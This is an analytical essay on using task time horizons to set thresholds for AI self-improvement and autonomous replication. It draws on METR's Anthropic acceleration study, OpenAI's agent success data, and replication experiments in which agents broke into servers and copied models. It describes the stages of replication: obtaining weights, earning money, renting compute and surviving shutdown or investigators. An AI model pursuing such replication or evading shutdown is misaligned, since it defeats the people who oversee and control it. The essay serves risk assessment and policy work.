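*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing OpenAI's Critical level with a time horizon, arguing that Critical comes too late. Six months at five times the normal pace would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress (about three, by the post's count) before the late indicator required a halt. Critical is also hard to measure, because OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare generations, say how many months "several" is, or provide a test for the superhuman scientist.

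The post also criticizes OpenAI for judging for itself whether a model has reached the level. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's tracked dangers with no outside evaluator. That still seems to be the case for GPT-6 Astra, whose card includes outside test results on biology and cybersecurity but only OpenAI's own on self-improvement.

The proposal would halt development when METR's 50% horizon crossed two months, as judged by an independent body. The post argues that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to produce a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. It describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary and says it may be too permissive, but treats having a concrete commitment in advance as more important than the exact number.

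A paper is a sensible unit because it requires connected work from an idea to a result. "Two months" could mean 333 hours of working time or about 1,460 hours of elapsed time, counting nights and weekends. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon, starting either from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could measure reliably in spring 2026, or from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon.

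| Meaning of "two months" | Hours | From 16 hours, doubling every 3.5 months | From 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 333 | 15 months | 11 months (October 2027) |
| Elapsed time | about 1,460 | 23 months | 19 months (June 2028) |

According to the post, a doubling time of about 3.5 months would leave "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare", which fits if the horizon is measured in elapsed time. But METR counts only working time, so a rule based on METR's number would apply about eight months sooner. A law would therefore have to give the horizon in hours.

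Whether a halt at two working months (333 hours) would come early enough depends on how fast automation rises compared with horizons. If automation follows the middle of Kwa's range and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would be doing about three-quarters of the research work when horizons reach 333 hours. Researchers would be four times as fast, and progress perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, so the halt would come before any of the three numerical milestones. If horizons double only every seven months, AI would be doing about 93% of the work at that horizon, and METR's tenfold milestone would already have passed. The recent trend is much closer to 3.6 months than to seven.

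Clymer and colleagues are more cautious about numbers in their workshop paper. They describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. They suggest tracking three warning signs: how much code AI agents write, how helpful technical staff find the agents, and to what extent the agents can do tasks that take human researchers weeks.

### Choosing problems, computing limits and teams of agents

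Researchers have to decide which problems are worth working on, but horizon tests mostly give the agent a problem that someone else has chosen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current benchmarks generally for focusing on software engineering and providing little evidence about how well AI can generate and prioritize ideas. By the share-of-work formula, if choosing problems takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, AI can make them at most ten times as fast, however long its horizon.

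AI may be able to help with research judgment. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Kwa sees the early stages of research judgment as an extension of the planning that agents already do when they write code. But picking the better of two ideas is much easier than thinking of a good one, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed in November 2026. Scale is another problem. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the frontier. For now, these limits are a good reason to doubt that a long time horizon in coding is enough to automate AI research.

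Limits on computing power affect how much a given amount of automation speeds up research. An agent can write an experiment in minutes and then wait days for it to run, and a thousand agents may have to share the same chips. Kwa replies that the relative importance of labor and computing has little effect on when AI reaches 99% of the work, because both are growing quickly. This reply works better for the date of automation than for the acceleration that follows, since α, which represents the same limit, greatly affects the comparison of milestones above. Agents could also ease the limit by wasting less computing power. OpenAI tests debugging partly because a bug can ruin an expensive experiment.

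A much shorter horizon might be enough, however, if agents work in teams. Chan and colleagues point out that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, day and night, as long as there were chips to run them on. If a company could split its 40-hour research tasks into 8-hour pieces, the horizon needed for a tenfold speed-up would fall, under the simple formula, from 360 hours to 72, which is less than twice GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon.

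If people divide the work and check the pieces, a tenfold speed-up is impossible when this takes more than a tenth of the time the research used to take. Agents could do this instead, but Cotra worries that dividing a long project may itself be a long task. The next experiment also often depends on the last result, and Kwa expects extra workers in parallel to be a poor substitute for faster work in sequence. These are reasons to expect less from a team of agents than its size suggests, but the team could still do better than one agent. A rule based on horizons would therefore need to require tests of the teams a company actually uses, because testing agents one at a time could miss much of what they can do together.

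## What has happened to AI research as horizons grew

Forecasters settled on horizons of two months or a year before anyone outside an AI company had closely studied how much AI was speeding up research inside one. Better evidence came in November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic, where the pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled, and OpenAI released figures on how often agents finish the work its researchers give them. Both cover a period when the longest measured horizons were between a workday and a week.

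### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to a company's internal records. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

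The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

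AP (2026) summed this up as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which was about well-specified tasks. Such tasks have a clear goal and an answer that somebody can check, and much of research has neither.

The 1.9 figure also depends on the choice of analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR pooled models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

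Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that, judging only by Anthropic's public models, the acceleration could be a single jump at Claude Mythos with the pace otherwise unchanged. Including the company's recent internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The case for a lasting change of pace therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

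Outsiders can't see most of the other evidence either. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to take much of the twofold judgment on METR's word. It helps that METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence.

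### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

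*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's numbers into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation with the pooled estimate of 1.4 gives a much smaller acceleration of 1.3-fold.

Even a modest acceleration of progress requires a large gain in researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. Suppose software supplied a share s of past progress and now improves m times as fast, while compute grows as before. Then:

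overall acceleration = s · m + (1 − s)

For the overall pace to double, m has to be 3 if software supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by a factor of m squared, or 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10, because a company that has been moving faster for months has also used up the easier ideas faster. She compares this to every researcher getting ten days of work done each calendar day, which is much better than having a team of ten.

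The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. In Kwa's model of research automation, output grows with labor raised to a power of at most about 0.35, while Cotra uses 0.5. At 0.35, making software progress two to three times as fast requires labor to be 7 to 23 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. Someone who doesn't believe that could conclude that compute matters less than Kwa thinks, or that progress at Anthropic has not doubled.

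Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, close to Cotra's estimate. If they are right, Anthropic had already reached METR's 2025 milestone, a tenfold speed-up of researchers, when horizons were around a work week. The simple share-of-work formula predicted that milestone at horizons of 48 to 144 hours, so it may have been more accurate than OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra suggested. But METR's research on developers has shown that staff reports are weak evidence for anything so precise.

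METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Few forecasters had expected this much acceleration so soon. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Mowshowitz was less surprised, pointing out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

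### What Anthropic said, and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on automated research, and METR has reviewed two of them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk was very low but thought the report hadn't shown this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion mainly on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

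METR also criticized Anthropic's reasoning for asking whether AI could fully automate research but overlooking the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate it well before then. Within six months, METR believed this had happened.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the company's next report still rated automated research "low", but with less confidence, because the best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished new models from one another. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were by then using Claude for a "large majority" of the code they merged into production. According to the report's public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

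*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

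This number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes the July version, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

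In its early November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. The disagreement is narrow, since an estimate of two with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 is too uncertain to show whether a company is above or below the threshold of two.

### How often agents finish research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI more directly measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier reads the sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. A November follow-up with the same main title extended the figures to October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)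 gives the rates at which agents succeeded without human intervention.

| Human time for the task | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 | Success that METR's typical curve predicts for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | about 93% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | about 88% |

The last column uses the formula h / (h + t), where h is GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours and t is the length of a task in the middle of each range. A model with that horizon should finish almost all three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of them unaided.

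If we fit a logistic curve to OpenAI's two ranges of task length, the horizon for real research work is roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about one-eighteenth of GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours. The research horizon doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run doubling time of seven. The exact values mean little because they rest on only two ranges, but a benchmark horizon seems to be a better guide to how fast agents are improving at research than to what they can do unaided today.

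The gap probably has several causes. Researchers' requests are less self-contained than METR's tasks, and the agent fails OpenAI's unaided measure if a person has to step in even once. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The two organizations may also measure task length differently. METR times newcomers, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer. This would make the true gap smaller than eighteenfold.

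The type of work matters as well. OpenAI estimates 79% unaided success at monitoring training runs and only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) points to how easily the work can be checked. METR found that agents complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when they can easily check their progress, as in rebuilding an existing program or making code run faster. In early results that METR reported in April from the MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuilt a codebase of 16,000 lines. Agents do much worse when a task calls for strategic judgment. Many research tasks are hard to check because somebody has to run a large experiment to find out whether an idea worked, and an agent can't learn from its mistakes very often if each attempt ties up costly chips.

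OpenAI cautions that researchers have delegated longer and higher-level tasks as agents have improved. Because neither the 23% nor the 46% figure comes from a fixed set of tasks, OpenAI's data can't show how much of the rise is due to better agents. The rise understates their improvement if the newer tasks are harder than older ones of the same length, but overstates it if researchers have instead learned which tasks suit an agent.

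In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, which helps reconcile this announcement with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A researcher running several agents can correct one while the others work, and so gain a lot even when the agents often need correcting.

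This weakens the inference from horizons to the pace of research. A horizon measures what an agent does alone, but a company can speed up its research while its agents still fail at most half-day tasks without help. METR's study covers Anthropic and the task data come from OpenAI, so they don't show both things happening at the same company. But the two are consistent, and OpenAI's staff also believe that agents are meaningfully accelerating their research.

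### Tasks that require judgment

People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote between January and August. This may be because researchers prefer to make these decisions themselves, or because agents are bad at them. METR's November 2026 capability update (Kinniment et al.) supports the second explanation, using tasks chosen to require judgment.

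METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful on the evaluation-design task. On another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

The probable cause is that companies train models largely on work that a program can grade, and no program can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If this is the reason, models could keep improving rapidly at code while their judgment lags, and human judgment would take up a growing share of research time.

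Two tasks are too few to measure how far behind judgment is, and designing evaluations that satisfy METR's staff is a high standard. The two tasks are still better evidence about judgment than Anthropic's capability index, which mostly covers tasks with clear answers. If research taste were already automated, at least a few of the designs would probably have been useful.

### From more code to more research

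In early 2025, METR ran its best-known experiment on AI and productivity, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Because the experiment tested early-2025 tools, it is weak evidence about the effects of late-2026 agents.

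METR's follow-up experiment pointed toward a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. As a result, the people and tasks that remained in the experiment were increasingly unlike those outside it. METR thought this probably hid some of the benefit, and in 2026 it changed the experiment's design. It also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. One is that participants in the earlier experiment were wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their work.

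Another METR paper from 2026 distinguishes three kinds of speed-up: on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Suppose AI lets a programmer build a chart in ten minutes that wasn't worth building when it would have taken five hours. The programmer is thirty times as fast at that task, but the chart may add almost nothing to the week's results. This distinction could explain part of the difference between Anthropic's reports of a twelvefold speed-up and the more modest figures from surveys of value.

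Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has analyzed the same problem for code. Kwa first assumes that the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, so every research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Suppose each took half of researchers' time before AI. Even if coding became instant, researchers could only double their results by spending all their time on the other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

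If a company's code output rises far more than twofold, this strict case can't fully explain the increase. Some of the additional code may replace other work, for example when a researcher tries ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to try, or much of it may be of little use. Either way, research need not rise in proportion to code. If research output were the square root of code multiplied by other work, an eightfold increase in code alone would make research only 2.8 times as fast.

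Kwa presents the assumptions and conclusion as personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. A commenter on the post described a similar experience in product development, where easier coding let the team test more ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before. OpenAI's data are similarly ambiguous. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, and an experiment's usefulness depends on the question it tests.

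Code output is therefore a poor measure of how close AI is to automating research. METR's estimate for Anthropic avoids this problem because it starts from how good the resulting models are, but it doesn't directly show what caused the improvement.

### The acceleration began below the week level

Comparing the acceleration with horizons requires knowing how capable the models were at the time, but nobody has published a horizon for Anthropic's internal models of July or October 2026. Public models allow a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra's was reported to be about 40 hours in November. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the estimate for mid-July is 33 hours when projected forward from February and 19 hours when projected back from November.

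Both figures are in the workday band. If Anthropic's internal models were two months ahead of public ones, the range becomes roughly 28 to 49 hours, which reaches into the week band. The first substantial acceleration therefore most likely came in the upper part of the workday band, and the twofold pace that METR found in October came around the boundary with the week band. METR's uncertainty about the size of the acceleration weakens this conclusion more than the uncertainty about the horizon does. If the true factor is 1.3, research had sped up by then, but not dramatically.

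Taken at face value, the finding counts against the proposal to halt development at a horizon of two working months (333 hours). That horizon is three to four doublings above the level at which Anthropic's July models may have crossed their early-warning threshold, so at the recent rate of growth the halt would come about 11 to 15 months later. Under Kwa's mid-range assumptions, a halt at 333 hours would come before progress had doubled, so either those assumptions were too cautious or METR's estimate for Anthropic is too high.

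Defenders of a month-long threshold could answer that a doubling under human direction is not yet the danger. Models still fail at judgment, METR rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, and OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold pace. This defense is fair if the rule is meant to stop AI from taking over research completely, but weaker if the rule is meant to leave time for preparation, because faster progress shortens the time between a warning and the capability it warns about.

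Lifland and colleagues have changed their forecasts accordingly. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give it up, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 500 hours by the end of that year, far below the roughly 8,000 hours that corresponded to Kokotajlo's requirement in the spring for an AI that only takes over coding. The group now supplements its older model with simpler methods that extrapolate research taste, staff reports of labor savings and the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, instead of time horizons.

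## Autonomous replication

METR judged a 20-hour horizon too short for autonomous replication but did not say what horizon would be long enough. No human expert has done the whole job, so any estimate has to start from the individual tasks involved.

To replicate autonomously, an AI would have to obtain a copy of its own model, earn money, acquire computers, and grow in number. It would also have to survive attempts to shut it down, which METR includes in its definition. Some of these stages take minutes, but survival has no fixed duration.

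### Which stages are long tasks

A model consists largely of its weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so copying one is a short task. An AI whose weights are secret would first have to get them out of the company that guards them, which could be a long task with steps that depend on one another. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) excludes this kind of escape from its definition of replication so that the threshold would still be useful after somebody had stolen or leaked a model.

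An AI could earn money by doing many short jobs. One of the smaller models tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) runs on a single data-center chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Running a copy would therefore cost $24 to $48 a day, which one or two small freelance jobs might cover. Renting the chip means opening an account and perhaps passing an identity check, which are also short tasks. An AI that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need the money, but it must be good at hacking.

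Installing a model on a new machine is also a short task. The agents in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes per copy, including the break-in. Nobody seems to have timed a person doing this, but a few hours is a reasonable guess for someone with the right skills.

Survival is harder to classify. Staying in operation for six months takes a lot of elapsed time, but much of the work might be hour-long jobs, such as paying a bill or replacing a closed account. Under METR's definition of a task, a thousand such jobs are still hour-long work. But METR thinks an expert would need more than 20 hours to set up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures. Avoiding investigators may also be one connected task, because the agent has to remember which identities it has used and what the investigators could already know.

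An AI that can copy itself mostly needs to repeat that process to grow in number. Kinniment and colleagues also expected a replicating AI to improve itself, which is a form of AI research and could require a much longer time horizon.

### Early tests of the parts

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, now called METR, built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. These ranged from finding a password in a file system to obtaining a consenting student's login details with a fake email. The agents completed only 9 of the 48 runs, all on four of the simplest tasks. None managed to set up a small language model on a rented server. One agent, asked to make sure its own software always restarted after a crash, wrote a command that could have shut that software down.

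Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks they considered easier than replication, so the agents' failure was good evidence that they couldn't replicate. Success would not have been enough to show that they could. The researchers also warned that the results could not rule out replication by the next generation of models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining weights, obtaining computers and money, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine the copy runs on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon is about an hour, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. Success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025.

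The models were best at obtaining computers and money and worst at installing copies and keeping access. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If the stages are independent, a 60% chance of success at each of four stages gives a 13% chance of completing all four.

Time horizons grew over the same period. AISI found that the best models' success rate on software tasks of an hour or more rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. The shared timing fits the idea that replication skills depend on horizons, but it is weak evidence because models were improving at almost everything.

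### The Fudan studies

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the computer they were running on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy in 9 of 10 trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in 5 of 10. Both models came out in 2024, before any model had reached a one-hour time horizon.

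A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 32 models could copy themselves onto a separate device that they could already access. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. Larger models did better, with the success rate rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

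The experiments show that the agents could plan and troubleshoot. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and in one failed run the agent shut down the program running its own model. The significance of the copying is disputed. In the first study's main trials, a working installation was already on the machine, so the agent mainly had to copy it and start the copy. A conventional computer virus could carry a model's files to a new machine without any intelligence. The term "red line" therefore suggests more danger than the trials demonstrated, because the agents didn't have to pay for a computer, break into one or keep a copy running while someone tried to stop it.

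The easy setting probably also explains why models did so well in Fudan's tests, while AISI found installing copies to be one of their weaknesses. Installing a copy can be a short task or a fairly long one, depending on how much of the setup someone has already done.

### Breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in a single test. Each agent had to break into a server the researchers had made vulnerable, install a model and its agent software there, and get the new copy to answer requests. Closed models like Claude can't copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead.

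The table compares the results with METR's horizons for three of the models. For GPT-5, it uses the longer estimate from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and the model's horizon rose by 55%. The last column gives the task length at which METR's typical curve would predict the success rate that Air and colleagues observed.

| Model | Time horizon | Working copies, excluding refusals | Task length that would predict this result |
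|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 3.5 hours | 0 of 47 | over 50 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5.3 hours | 6 of 37 (16%) | 28 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 29 of 36 (81%) | 3 hours |

Success rose with the horizon, but task length doesn't explain the results. If it did, the last column would show about the same number in every row. Success jumped between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, mostly because Opus 4.6 usually got the copied model to respond and Opus 4.5 rarely did. Opus 4.5 already broke into the server every time and transferred the model in 32 of 37 runs. A horizon averages over many kinds of task, so it can easily fail to reflect a change in one skill that a whole chain of steps depends on.

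Small models also did surprisingly well. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, succeeded in 33% of runs, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is much newer and more capable than GPT-5. Air and colleagues excluded runs in which a model refused to take part, including 46 of GPT-5.4's 82 runs.

Copies of a model could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first server, and copies of it succeeded 9% of the time on a second and 6% on a third. Each server had a different weakness, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse. At those rates, a chain of three copies, with one attempt at each server, would succeed about once in a thousand tries. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies across three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

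The servers had none of the usual defenses, and the researchers told the agent where to find its target. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle in the real world to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Their results are good evidence that copying onto an undefended machine no longer requires a frontier model, but much weaker evidence about copying onto defended machines.

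Anthropic researchers then asked whether a small model could spread across cheap household devices, which are much more common than servers with data-center chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. This fits the task-length argument better than Palisade's results do, since the complete job is longer than any of its steps.

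The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the full copying cycle, and that in 4 of 5 trials it reached all eight machines on a closed test network. These machines imitated Android devices with no login protection. The imitated devices were too small to run the model directing the process, so it ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking. His objection is fair as a description of the network test, because the devices never ran the model that directed the process.

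In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. They estimate that a population of such replicators might take days to double, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central machine to switch off. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they expect them to match GLM-5.2 on the test by the end of 2026.

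As these results improved, companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply its third level of safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint", and removed it from that level's capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. METR's current approach to loss of control covers alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research, but has no separate heading for replication.

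### How long a horizon survival requires

Autonomous replication may require a long time horizon because the AI would have to operate under hostile conditions, which METR also weighed heavily in its 20-hour judgment. A software agent can usually fix a bug and try again, but an AI that fails to deceive a fraud team may lose its money, accounts and computers all at once.

This could be demanding even if every job is short. Suppose a single copy must complete one job a day, each job would take a person an hour, and any failure is fatal. To have an even chance of lasting 180 days, the copy needs a 99.6% chance of success at each job. The table shows, for each of three curves, the time horizon needed for that reliability and how long a copy with a 40-hour horizon would have an even chance of surviving.

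| Curve | Horizon for an even chance of lasting 180 days | Days at which a 40-hour model has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 180 hours | 40 |
| METR's typical logistic curve | about 260 hours | 28 |
| Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | about 5,700 hours | 9 |

Hour-long jobs can therefore require a horizon of more than a month, or nearly three working years on the last curve. The range is so wide because nobody has measured which curve is right at 99.6% reliability. The calculation also assumes that each job succeeds or fails independently. Repeated runs of one AI at one task usually have the same outcome, so a copy that has paid its bills for a month can probably keep doing so until something changes. Most everyday failures also aren't fatal, since a copy that loses one account may have another. Both corrections shorten the required horizon, though it would be longer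 if a determined investigator were pursuing the copy.

Autonomous replication may not need a long horizon, because no single copy has to last. A population grows if the average copy makes more than one successor before it is shut down. On METR's curve, a copy with a 40-hour horizon would last 41 days on average in the example above. If it tried to copy itself once a day and 6% of attempts worked, as on Palisade's third server, it would leave about 2.5 successors. Kinniment and colleagues had this kind of growth in mind when they argued that, once an AI can replicate, people have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years.

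Starting with many copies also makes the population less likely to die out by chance. If copies multiply and disappear at constant rates, and each leaves R successors on average, a line that starts with one copy dies out with probability 1/R when R is above one. With R = 2, that probability is one-half, and the probability that ten independent lines all die out is about one in a thousand.

Copies of the same model share weaknesses, however. If a cloud company learns to recognize one copy, it can look for all of them, and one security update can block a route that every copy relies on. Suitable machines may also run out. Palisade's 6% comes from undefended servers, so the real-world rate could be low enough to bring R below one. A population's survival may then depend more on how defenders respond than on a few extra hours of time horizon.

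Human accomplices would lower the requirement further. A person could pass an identity check, supply the first computer or repair a copy that stopped working. Replication with continuing human help would not be autonomous as METR defines it, but it could cause much of the same harm. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI that spreads on its own initiative from one that criminals or governments release deliberately. Deliberate release looks like the nearer danger, because there are already people who would want the AI to survive, and AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate in its tests.

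A horizon in the month band is a more plausible minimum for a single AI without accomplices than one in the workday band, though the choice of curve could make that minimum much higher. The workday band may already be enough for a population of AIs that people release on poorly defended machines. Claude Opus 4.6 was in that band when it made working copies in 81% of Palisade's runs, and anyone can download the smaller models that sometimes succeeded.

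## Human solve times for hacking challenges

Researchers use solve times from hacking competitions, which people have held for decades, to express the cyber skill of AI in hours of human work. Nobody has timed a person copying an AI from server to server.

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams attack programs and systems that the organizers have deliberately made vulnerable. A successful attack reveals a secret piece of text called the flag, which the team submits for points. A challenge's first solve time is how long the fastest team took to submit its flag. These times are easy to collect and come from skilled people who were trying to be quick.

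### The fastest team and the typical expert

METR averages the times of the professionals who succeed at a task. A first solve time is the time of the fastest team out of perhaps a hundred, so it tends to fall as more teams enter, even if the teams are no more skilled.

Suppose teams' solve times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 2.3, about the usual spread between individuals on METR's tasks. The fastest of 100 teams would then typically take one-eighth as long as the median team. If the median team took a workday, the first solve time would be about an hour, which is one horizon band lower. With only 20 teams, the fastest would still typically take less than a quarter of the median time.

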